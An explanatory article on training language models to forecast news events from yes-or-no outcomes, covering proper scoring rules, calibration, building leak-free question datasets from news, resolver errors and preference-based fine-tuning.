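# Training language models to forecast real-world events from news with only yes-or-no outcomes as labels

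## What a yes-or-no outcome can teach a forecaster

Outcome-based training teaches a language model to assign probabilities to future events. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue any text it is given. The model receives a question about something that has not yet happened, along with news from before a fixed date, and answers with a probability between 0 and 1. Once the outcome is known, a formula scores the answer against it, and training adjusts the model so that its later answers tend to score better. Nobody tells the model what probability it should have given or how it should have reasoned.

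Forecasting events from news is a form of judgmental forecasting, which Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) distinguish from statistical forecasting in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*. Statistical methods extrapolate from many past observations of the same quantity. Judgmental forecasters use news, background knowledge and general reasoning, so they can handle events with few precedents, such as a ceasefire or a change of government.

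### One question and its outcome

Lightning Rod Labs, a company that trains forecasting models, has built a dataset of such questions from news. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) includes one with its full inputs. It is set on 4 December 2025, during Vladimir Putin's visit to Delhi for the 23rd India–Russia summit. The forecaster must predict whether an official statement from the summit will confirm, by 15 January 2026, a new rupee–ruble payment mechanism that bypasses SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. To count, the announced system must be ready for use or already in deployment, not merely "under discussion".

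Five news summaries come with the question. According to the first, from ETV Bharat on 3 December, officials expect agreements on settling trade in local currencies, but it mentions no new system ready to deploy. Another, from 29 November, covers plans to link the two countries' payment networks but gives no timeline. The other three are about Russia's search for new clearing channels and the wider shift away from the dollar. The model reads the summaries, writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. Suppose it answers 0.10. The question resolved no, so the label is 0.

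The wording of the criteria favours no, although a reader going by the mood of the summaries would lean towards yes, since both governments plainly want such a system. A good forecaster has to distinguish a plan from a working payment system and know roughly how often summits lead to finished systems within six weeks. The label, a single 0, contains none of this. It doesn't even show that 0.10 was a good forecast, because an event with a true chance of 0.40 also fails to happen more often than not.

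A *binary question* concerns a future event and resolves to yes (1) or no (0) by a stated date, and that answer is its *outcome*. The *prediction date*, 4 December in the example, is the date from which the model must forecast, without access to any later information. *Leakage* occurs when later information reaches the model anyway, which can happen through the prompt, the choice of questions, or the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) write the task as a conditional probability, P(Z = 1 | I), the chance that the event Z happens given the information I available strictly before the prediction date.

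### Why the true probability scores best

The *Brier score* of a forecast p with outcome y is the squared difference, (p − y)². Lower is better. An answer of 0.10 to the summit question scores 0.01, and an answer of 0.40 scores 0.16. Researchers average the score over many questions, and in training they use its negative as the reward, so that higher is better. A forecaster who always says 0.50 scores 0.25 whatever happens. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025) calls this score the ignorance benchmark.

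The 0.25 benchmark applies only to the binary scale, which runs from 0 to 1. For questions with several options, some studies add up the squared errors of all the options, so the scale runs from 0 to 2. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this second scale on a mixture of binary and multi-option questions, and reports that training improved a model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. Uniform guessing scored 0.771 there, so comparing the model's scores with 0.25 would wrongly suggest that it did worse than guessing.

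The other common choice is the *log score*, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is log p after a yes and log(1 − p) after a no. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

Both scores share a property without which the method would not work. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution from which the observation really comes, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Let q be the true probability of the event and p the report. With probability q the event happens and the loss is (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it does not, and the loss is p². The expected loss is therefore

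q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for reporting anything other than the true probability. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, as strict properness requires. The second term does not depend on p. It measures how uncertain the event itself is, from zero for a certainty to a maximum of 0.25 for a fair coin, and no forecaster can reduce it without better information.

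The second term also means that Brier scores from different question sets can't be compared without knowing how hard each set was. Perfect reporting gives an expected score of 0.0475 when every question's true probability is 0.05, and 0.25 when every true probability is 0.50.

As a worked example, take q = 0.7. The second term is then 0.21 for everybody.

| Report p | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error | Expected log score |
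|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.0900 | 0.4900 | 0.2100 | 0.42 | −0.611 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 | 0.32 | −0.935 |
| 1.00 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.3000 | 0.30 | −∞ |

The first term penalizes the report of 0.50 by 0.04 and the report of 0.95 by 0.0625. So a forecaster who correctly thinks the event is likely but reports 0.95 does worse on average than one who expresses no opinion by reporting 0.50. The log score ranks the reports in the same order and is also strictly proper, but training with the two rules can produce different models in practice.

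*Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) uses absolute error as its example of a scoring rule that is not proper. If a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.7, the expected error falls as the forecast moves towards 1, so the forecaster should report 1. A model trained to minimise average absolute error would therefore learn to answer 0 or 1.

### Why nobody has to know the true probability

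The proof uses q, and nobody ever observes q. The summit took place once. What saves the method is that the comparison between two forecasts does not need it. If one forecaster says a and another says b about the same event, the difference between their Brier scores is

(y − a)² − (y − b)² = a² − b² − 2y(a − b).

The squared outcome cancels, so the score difference is linear in y. Since y equals q on average, the expected score difference is exactly (q − a)² − (q − b)², the difference between the two forecasters' squared distances from the true probability. The score difference computed from a single 0 or 1 is therefore correct on average for each question separately.

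Comparisons of average scores become more reliable with more questions. Lai and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the variance, the difference between two forecasters' average scores, computed from outcomes, converges with probability 1 to the difference computed from the true probabilities as the number of questions grows. Their theorem lets forecasters take earlier outcomes into account and allows every event to have its own probability, so no event has to repeat.

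The number of questions needed to tell which of two forecasters is better depends on how much their forecasts differ. If events have q = 0.7, an overconfident forecaster who always says 0.95 scores better than one who always says 0.70 whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten. Over 100 independent questions, the overconfident forecaster stays ahead only if at least 83 of the events happen. The expected number is 70, and the chance of 83 or more is well under one in a hundred. Questions that depend on the same underlying event, such as a dozen markets on one election, are not independent and provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions.

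The q in these formulas depends on what the forecaster knows. On 4 December, a negotiator in the Kremlin and someone who had read five news summaries could have held very different but equally valid probabilities. Ye and colleagues account for this in analysing a model that searches for its own evidence. They distinguish the probability supported by all the news available on the date from the probability supported by the articles the model found. The model's shortfall consists of an information gap between these two probabilities and a reporting gap between the second one and the probability the model states. Maximising a strictly proper score is the same as minimising the sum of the two gaps. A better score alone does not show whether the model has become better informed or has merely learned to state its probabilities better.

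### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

Two further measures help separate those cases. A forecaster has good *calibration* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events it gives a probability of 0.7 happen. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so one outcome cannot show whether a single forecast of 0.7 is calibrated.

The usual summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Forecasts are sorted into groups of similar probability, commonly ten, and the ECE is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency across the groups, weighted by group size. If a model forecasts 0.9 on 100 questions, of which 75 resolve yes, and 0.2 on another 100, of which 20 do, the gaps are 0.15 and 0, and the ECE is 0.075. The first group shows *overconfidence*, meaning forecasts closer to 0 or 1 than the frequencies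 justify. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at an event with Emmanuel Macron, one of the paper's trained models wrote that this was extremely unlikely and then gave it a probability of 0.000.

*Discrimination* is how well the forecasts rank events that happened above events that did not. Its usual measure, the AUC-ROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen yes question received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen no question, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC-ROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every forecast would leave a model's AUC-ROC unchanged but could make its calibration much worse.

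A forecaster can also be well calibrated with no discrimination if it always answers with the *base rate*, the share of questions that resolve yes. The base rate is often far from one half. In the dataset with the summit question, it was 27.0% for the training questions and 28.5% for the evaluation questions. A forecaster that ignored the news and answered 0.27 every time would be almost perfectly calibrated on the evaluation set, and by the formula above its Brier score would be about 0.204. The untrained model in that study, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.186, which is much closer to 0.204 than to the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 0.50.

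*Forecasting with RL*, a worked recipe from Thinking Machines, the company behind the Tinker training service, includes a similar comparison. Converted to Brier scores, a constant answer of 0.50 scores 0.250 on its held-out questions, a constant answer at the training base rate scores 0.229, and the untrained model Qwen3.8-27B scores 0.200. A model that initially assigns too high a probability to dramatic events can therefore improve a good deal by learning that most of them do not happen, which is real knowledge about the questions but requires no insight into any particular one.

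### From a score to a change in the model

A language model gains its general abilities from a first, very large round of training on text. *Fine-tuning* then trains the model further for a narrower purpose, adjusting either its existing weights or a small set of added weights.

The model picks its words partly by chance, so the same question can produce different lines of reasoning and different final probabilities. Each sampled answer, including its reasoning, is a *rollout*. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces rollouts, a rule assigns each one a reward, and an update to the weights makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. For the summit question, the reward could be the negative Brier score, and the update would make a rollout ending in 0.05 more likely relative to one ending in 0.40. Turtel and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per question in their scoring-rule experiments.

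The reward depends only on the final number, but the update applies to the whole rollout, including the reasoning before it, so an outcome can change how a model reasons even though no one has graded the reasoning. The update also reinforces poor reasoning that happens to produce a number near the outcome, and training relies on such accidents averaging out over thousands of questions. The model will not see the summit question again, so it has to learn a habit that also helps on other questions, such as checking whether an announced plan would satisfy the criteria.

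### Past events as a stand-in for the future

Collecting thousands of outcomes would take a long time if every forecast had to wait for its event. Zou and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that models have an advantage over people here. People today can't practise judging how likely the Soviet Union's collapse looked in 1980, because they already know it happened, but a model can be trained on that question if its training text ends early enough. A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its original training data contain nothing. Researchers can ask the model about later events whose outcomes they already know, and score its forecasts immediately.

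Zou and colleagues' Autocast dataset combined 6,707 questions from public forecasting tournaments with a news archive ordered by date. Their best model got 65% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 92% for the human crowd. From 2025 on, Turtel, Franklin, Schoenegger and others used resolved outcomes to train models on their own sampled reasoning and forecasts. AlphaBet, from October 2026, extends this approach to a model that searches for news itself on several dates before each event resolves.

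*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-32B on forecasts with prediction dates from July 2024 to January 2025, and all the events resolve after the model's knowledge cutoff. The test forecasts start in February 2025, so they also cover a period that the fine-tuning did not. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes similar training by Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, on about 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025, also after its model's knowledge cutoff. Mantic's test questions were new to the model, but they came from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025, a period that the training questions also covered. The supply of post-cutoff questions is finite for any one model, and a newer model with a later cutoff needs newer questions.

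A model can also train on real outcomes as they arrive. *FutureWorld* (2026) did this and saved a copy of the model after each of eight consecutive days. When the copies answered the same 500 questions, accuracy generally rose from one day's copy to the next. Live training removes the need to reconstruct what was knowable on a past date, but the model can learn only as fast as events resolve.

With past events, the argument depends on knowing the model's cutoff date, which developers do not always publish. In its recipe, Thinking Machines relies on reports that Qwen3.8's own answers place its cutoff in early 2025, and warns that the publisher has not verified this. If the true cutoff is later, some training questions test memory, and the model earns high rewards for confidence that would be unjustified on questions about the real future. Ye and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by starting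 their prediction dates after the model's public release. They trained a version of GLM-4.5-Air released on 28 July 2025, and their earliest prediction date is 1 August.

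## Making training questions from news without revealing the future

Asking only about events that happened after a model's release keeps the outcomes out of its weights. But the question and the articles in the prompt can still reveal the outcome, because people or programs usually write the question and collect the articles after the event, when the answer is public. Training on such questions rewards a model for spotting the leaked answer, which doesn't help it predict events that haven't happened yet.

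### The procedure

Developers build these datasets in roughly the same seven steps:

1. Choose a source of dated news. Several of the datasets below use CC-News, a free archive from the non-profit Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots do not change after collection.
2. Fix the prediction date.
3. Write the question, with resolution criteria that state the deadline and define what counts as a yes.
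4. Gather articles from before the prediction date for the model's prompt.
5. Establish the outcome from later articles, usually with a second language model called the *resolver*.
6. Discard ambiguous, trivial, duplicate or leaky questions.
7. Split the rest by time, so that the model trains on earlier questions and faces later ones in the test.

Some developers write questions from news published before the prediction date, and a resolver determines the outcome later. Others give a language model an article about something that has already happened and ask it to write a question that the article answers. The second method needs no separate search for the outcome, but because the article includes the outcome, information about it tends to leak into the question's wording.

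### Questions from markets and questions from news

Prediction markets offer ready-made questions written before the outcome is known, and their prices give forecasts to compare the model with. But the supply of questions is limited. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, count 3,700 training questions in one early study that drew on several markets and 10,000 in later work that used only one, Polymarket.

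Many prediction-market questions are also unsuitable. On Manifold, which uses play money, users resolved between 1,000 and 6,000 questions a month in the second half of 2024, according to Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. More than half had fewer than 12 forecasters, and some were personal questions such as "Will I lift weights today?" Polymarket leans towards sport and cryptocurrency. Of the 914 Polymarket questions in ForecastBench, a widely used forecasting test, 468 were about sport.

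Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, selected 1,568 Polymarket events that had been open for more than a week, with active trading and enough earlier news to support a forecast. They asked about each event on several dates, which gave 6,122 forecasting tasks. They also removed events where the market already put the probability of the eventual outcome close to 1. This rule depends on the outcome, so it can leak a little information about it. Suppose the market correctly prices 100 favourites at 0.97. The rule would drop the 97 or so that win and keep the few that lose, and a model trained on the remainder would learn to expect upsets.

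Lee and colleagues point out that public databases of economic figures or armed conflicts could supply hundreds of thousands of questions, but many of the answers would be correlated. In a boom, most economic indicators rise, and a model trained on that period may learn only to predict increases. News covers a wider range of events, and language models can turn it into questions in large numbers. In their Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues added 100,000 generated questions to their original 10,000.

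### Future-as-Label: writing forwards

For the Future-as-Label dataset, Turtel and colleagues froze a collection of English-language news at each prediction date and generated a binary question from it about an event that should resolve later. They excluded articles with missing or ambiguous publication times. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash resolved the questions, with access to later news and archives. This resolver stayed fixed during training and worked without access to the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise to the labels, but the forecaster can't learn to influence its decisions. They dropped any question the resolver could not settle with high confidence.

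The resulting 5,620 questions were split into 5,120 for training and 500 for a test set. A second test set held 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. The last training forecast is dated 30 January 2025, and the first test forecast is dated 1 February.

This split is by prediction date, and the questions take from days to several weeks to resolve. A training question from late January can therefore resolve in mid-February, and its outcome may give information about the answer to a test question dated 1 February. The earlier Polymarket study by Turtel and colleagues was stricter and required every test forecast to come after the last training question had resolved. Ye and colleagues achieve the same in Forecast-Dojo by requiring each event to open and close within one window, either before March 2026 for training or from March to May 2026 for testing.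 They discard events that cross the boundary.

### OpenForesight: writing backwards

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built the much larger OpenForesight dataset by working backwards from known outcomes to questions. Most of the answers are names of people or places. The model gives its best guess and a probability that the guess is right. Another model checks the guess against the true answer, so the label is still a 1 or a 0.

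One sample question from their method is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. It comes from a Guardian live blog published that day. The wording does not name the answer, Yulia Svyrydenko, but it implies that parliament confirmed someone. A forecaster on the prediction date would have had to allow for a postponed or failed vote.

The training set began with 248,321 articles from June 2023 to April 2025. Forbes and the Hindustan Times supplied three-quarters of them, partly because agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press no longer let Common Crawl copy their pages. DeepSeek-v3 wrote three questions per article, and a second model, Llama-4-Maverick, checked and edited them.

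| Step | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Write three questions per article | – | 744,963 |
| Check that the question looks forward and the article clearly settles it | 449,689 | 295,274 |
| Keep the best question from each article | 138,014 | 157,260 |
| Rewrite or discard questions that reveal the answer | 6,760 | 150,500 |
| Filter by type of answer, removing numbers | 88,221 | 62,279 |
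| Keep questions that resolve after 1 January 2024 | 10,096 | 52,183 |

Questions most often failed the first check because the article did not unambiguously support the proposed answer. The check for revealed answers removed few questions but changed many. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word, although the instructions forbade it. The second model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and an exact text search caught the rest.

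Chandak and colleagues then tested the filtering by training the same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, separately on three versions of the data. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting than before training. They tentatively suggest that it learned shortcuts, such as looking for the answer in the question. The model improved when trained on 30,000 questions that had been through only the leakage step, and improved more when trained on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter, in a third of the training steps. All of the 10,000 came from Forbes, so the source may account for part of the difference between the last two versions. The damage from the unfiltered questions matters more because it shows that more data does not make up for leakage.

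To check the finished dataset, the team gave a larger model each question with its source article, and the model answered 95% correctly. The training set cost about $2,200 to generate, or roughly four cents a question.

### Articles that know too much

The simplest way to find earlier articles is to use a search engine with a date limit, but the pages it returns often contain later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They collected about 100 pages for each question through Google, with the limit set to the day the question opened. A third of the pages contained information from after that day. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave strong evidence about the outcome, and for 41%, at least one page stated it outright. The corresponding figures for DuckDuckGo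 were 81% and 55%.

The leaks had a large effect on scores. The team took 93 binary questions from 2025 for which Google had returned the answer, and had GPT-OSS-120B forecast them. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with the strongly leaking pages. These questions were chosen because they leaked, so the difference is larger than it would be over a typical set, but researchers who relied on such a search could mistake a drop of this size for forecasting skill.

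Later information gets through in several ways. Publishers sometimes edit old pages. For a question opened in November 2021 about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a tracker first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. An unedited 2016 article on the same subject had a box of related stories, including one about a launch in December 2023. Some dates are wrong, as on a page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland's entry into NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal an outcome. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and lists no war, a reader can infer that there was none by 2024.

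Search ranking can leak information about the future even when every page returned is old, because the ranking reflects what later turned out to matter. Inspecting the pages would not reveal this leak. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

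Frozen copies of news articles keep out later edits, but they still need correct dates. Ye and colleagues date the 18.8 million articles in Forecast-Dojo by the publisher's metadata and fall back on the crawl time, when Common Crawl copied the page. They remove articles dated after the prediction date before ranking the rest. The crawl time is safer because a copy cannot contain anything added after it was made, whereas the publisher's date may be earlier than an edit already in the text. Chandak and colleagues allow for such errors by supplying only articles from at least a month before the question resolves.

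Frozen copies alone don't solve the ranking problem. Both teams rank articles with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a 2025 model that matches texts by meaning. The model predates Forecast-Dojo's test events, but the way it associates people and places may reflect events that happened after OpenForesight's 2024 questions. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking by word counts or with an older model, though the results are less relevant.

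Developers who need live search combine several filters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a date limit on the search, a language model that looks for leaks in the results, date limits on the forecaster's other tools, and a block on web pages that record the outcome. *OracleProto* (2026) reports an audit of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter, 137 of which still stated a fact from after the cutoff. If leaks were spread evenly, a forecaster that read 20 results per question would see at least one leak on about a quarter of questions, though many of the leaked facts would be irrelevant to the answer.

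As another of their three precautions in the Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to look for later information in the headlines for each test question and excluded the questions it flagged. For the training questions, they relied only on the search service's date limit, so the model may have trained on some prompts that contained the answer.

Removing articles that leak later information can also make a question too easy. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an article that originally pointed to the wrong outcome and was corrected after the event. A forecaster at the time would have read the misleading version, but if a filter discards the corrected page, the model sees neither version.

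### Questions that give away their answers

News reports mostly cover things that happened, so backward questions have the same bias. Paleka and colleagues found a question in an earlier dataset that asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this beforehand, so the question itself is strong evidence that the answer is yes. They estimated that more than 90% of the questions in that dataset were overly specific in this way, though they acknowledged that the estimate was subjective.

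They also tested for the problem by training DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to guess outcomes from the wording of the questions alone, without any news. It was right more than 80% of the time on a version of the dataset balanced so that always answering yes would score 50%. Its accuracy was 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold. Such a weak, old model is very unlikely to be forecasting events in 2024, so nearly all of its success must come from patterns in how people or programs phrase the questions. One remedy is to add altered versions of each question that resolve the other way, but Paleka and colleagues found that these were often just as unnaturally specific. Writing questions forwards removes the cause, because the writer doesn't know the outcome either.

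Late reporting is a separate problem for backward questions. An article from June may describe a decision made in March, so a question based on it would ask for a forecast of something newspapers had already covered in April. For OpenForesight, the model that writes the question proposes a resolution date, and Chandak and colleagues use that date or the article's publication date, whichever is earlier. For their test set, they also had a model with web search find the earliest date on which each answer was known. That date fell within the test period, as required, for only 64% of the questions. They did not run this check on the training questions because of its cost, so many of those probably ask about old news.

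The choice of questions can reveal the answers even when the wording is neutral. Suppose 100 questions are asked on 1 January about whether different events will happen by the end of the year, and 20 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the months. A dataset built on 1 July from the questions resolved by then will contain about ten, all answered yes, because a no answer cannot be final until the year ends. A forecaster could therefore score perfectly on this dataset by always answering 1.

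Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another had this flaw. They would fix this by keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time the dataset was built. The remaining precaution in the Polymarket study has the same effect in practice, because it admits only test questions whose *scheduled* closing date had passed.

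### Memory in the weights

The model's training data may also include the outcome already. Developers publish knowledge cutoffs as a guide for users, not a guarantee. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They add that it may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. A model's release date is a firm limit, because its weights do not change afterwards.

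OpenForesight's training questions do not follow this limit. They start in January 2024, while the Qwen3 models were released in April 2025 and usually output October 2023 or June 2024 when prompted for their cutoff. Chandak and colleagues accept that some training questions may be about events before the model's cutoff, and require only the test questions to come after its release date.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that a common check for memorised outcomes, comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff, doesn't work. The study scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score relative to the human crowd. Models legitimately know more about the weeks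 just after their cutoff than about later months, which produces the same pattern as leakage.

They also explain why a faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a score. Suppose memory moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from where it would otherwise have been towards the true outcome. The error is then multiplied by (1 − w), and the Brier score, which squares the error, by (1 − w)². For an event that happened, a forecast of 0.40 made without any memory of the outcome scores 0.36. If memory moves that forecast halfway to the outcome, it becomes 0.70 and the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. Zhang and Stadie measure the effect by looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at a known training cutoff, or by comparing the model with a similar one whose training data ended earlier.

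Using only events after the cutoff leaves a short and perhaps unrepresentative period to train on. Lee and colleagues propose adding questions about past events that models recall poorly, such as which of two products sold better, or questions based on invented news reports in which a known event turns out differently. They leave open whether training on these questions would improve forecasts of real events.

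A model also learns outcomes from the training questions themselves. If it learns who won an election and is then asked about the primaries, it is no longer forecasting. Turtel and colleagues therefore showed their model each Polymarket question once, in chronological order, and report severe overfitting when they repeated questions. Paleka and colleagues object that strict ordering only teaches a model to predict a short way ahead of what it has just learned. Chandak and colleagues, who went through their data five times, saw no notable difference between chronological and random order. Their tens of thousands of questions covered unrelated subjects, so one outcome may seldom have helped predict another, whereas market questions cluster around the same elections and matches.

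### When the resolver is wrong

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, measured how often an automatic resolver makes mistakes. They avoided most of the leakage problems by asking about future events and waiting for the outcomes. In autumn 2025, research agents (language models that can search the web) turned 2,500 news articles and company reports into 14,073 questions about the rest of the year. Other agents graded the questions, and 1,499 remained after the researchers kept only those with top marks for quality, clarity and ease of resolution and removed duplicates.

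In January 2026, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each outcome, and a fourth, running on Claude Opus 4.5, handled disagreements. An expert then resolved 100 of the questions by hand. The automatic answer was wrong in four cases: one false yes, one false no, and two questions that should have been annulled because the named source had not published the necessary data. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. They estimate that 3.9% of questions should be annulled, compared with about 8% on Metaculus.

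Resolving a question carefully by hand took 13 minutes on average. At that pace, the 5,120 training questions of Future-as-Label would have taken about 1,100 hours, which explains why developers accepted some errors. The measured error rate does not apply to that dataset, because a single, older model resolved its questions.

The resolvers struggled most to establish that something had *not* happened. If no newspaper reports an American attack on Greenland, there was none. But newspapers may not cover additions to the US Treasury's sanctions list, so a lack of reports can't settle whether the Treasury added at least five Venezuela-related names. The Gemini agents found no reports and answered that question incorrectly. Only a search of the official database would have settled it.

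Label errors bias what a model learns however many questions are added, and the bias depends on the direction of the errors. If a resolver flips 5% of labels at random, events with a true chance of 0.02 will be labelled yes 6.8% of the time, and training will push the model towards 0.068. Forecasts near 0.5 will barely change. If the resolver instead overlooks one yes in ten, events with a true chance of 0.30 will appear to happen 27% of the time, and the model will learn to forecast too low on the obscure subjects where reports are hard to find.

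Random label errors are especially harmful under the log score, because the penalty for a confident forecast has no limit when the label is wrong. Paleka and colleagues work through an example where true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 5% of labels flipped, a forecaster that stays between about 0.09 and 0.91 gets a better log score than one that always reports the true probability.

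### Why most questions resolve no

Of the 1,499 questions from Bosse and colleagues, 29.1% resolved yes, close to the roughly 30% on Metaculus. The share of yes answers depends heavily on how the questions are generated. Forward questions often start from an announcement and ask whether the thing will happen by a deadline. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announces a plan and the deadline is three months away, the answer is almost always no, because institutions are slow. Backward yes-or-no questions lean toward yes, since the source article was usually written because something happened.

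A question's outcome depends on its criteria as much as on its topic. If the rupee–ruble question had accepted a statement that the two governments were discussing a payment system, the same summit could well have produced a yes. The share of yes outcomes in a dataset therefore depends partly on how its question writers tend to set criteria, and a model trained on it will learn those habits along with whatever it learns about the world.

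## Training on the model's own forecasts, ranked by what happened

The simplest way to train on resolved questions is to have a model answer each one several times, pick the answers that turned out well, and fine-tune a model to imitate them. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, did this with 3,762 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms, all resolved before June 2023.

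### Imitating the forecasts that beat the crowd

Halawi and colleagues collected 16 candidate forecasts for each question and date. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 each answered under four prompts for each of two sets of news articles. This produced 73,632 written forecasts, and the team kept only those with a better Brier score than the platform's combined human forecast.

They noticed that this rule could make the fine-tuned model overconfident. For example, suppose each event in a group of questions has a true probability of 0.7, the crowd forecasts 0.70, and the model's candidate forecasts are 0.60 and 0.80. The rule keeps 0.80 when the event happens and 0.60 when it doesn't, because those forecasts beat the crowd's. Seven in ten of the kept forecasts are then 0.80, so the average is 0.74, even though the crowd was exactly right.

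As precautions, the team discarded any forecast more than 0.15 away from the crowd's and, in the remaining answers, replaced the model's number with the average of its forecast and the crowd's. In the example, the numbers to imitate become 0.75 and 0.65, with an average of 0.72, which halves the distortion.

Only 13,253 forecasts, or 18%, passed both tests. For budget reasons, the team fine-tuned GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent. They left the step-by-step instructions out of the training prompts so the model had to learn to reason that way without being told to.

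The finished system combined three forecasts from the fine-tuned model with three from an untuned GPT-4. On 914 later questions, it had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd. With only untuned GPT-4, the system scored 0.186, and also removing the news articles worsened its score to 0.206. Fine-tuning therefore improved the score by 0.007, about a third of the improvement from the news articles.

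The system was slightly underconfident, despite the worry about overconfidence, and rarely gave very low probabilities. Halawi and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught the underlying model to hedge. Their selection rule may also have contributed. If the crowd's forecast is already 0.03 and the event doesn't happen, only a forecast below 0.03 counts as better, so few confident answers get into the training data.

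The method also needs a human forecast for every training question, which rules out the large datasets generated from news. And it throws away the worse answers, which could show the model what to avoid.

### Two forecasts for each question

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (February 2025), Turtel and colleagues used the worse answers as well as the better ones, and needed no human forecasts. They trained two small models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 14B, each with 14 billion weights. DeepSeek had made the second by training a smaller model on the reasoning of its large R1 model.

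The team started with 9,800 Polymarket questions that resolved between July and mid-December 2024. For each question, the model read news summaries, wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability. It then answered the same question again, up to four times, until it gave a different probability. If it never did, the team dropped the question, because identical forecasts can't be ranked. That left 9,427 questions with two forecasts each.

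Of the two forecasts for a question, the one closer to the outcome ranks higher. If the event did not happen, 4% ranks above 8%. Each question thus provides one ranked pair of answers, each with its full reasoning.

Turtel and colleagues trained on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, had developed for training chatbots on human judgements of which of two replies is better. A language model assigns a probability to any text it could write, so one can compute how likely it is to produce the winning answer w and the losing answer l. DPO compares these probabilities in the model being trained, π, with those in a frozen copy of the original model, π₀. The loss for one pair is

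−log σ( β × [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The expression in square brackets is the *log-ratio*. It starts at zero, because the two models are identical, and grows as training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round produce the largest updates.

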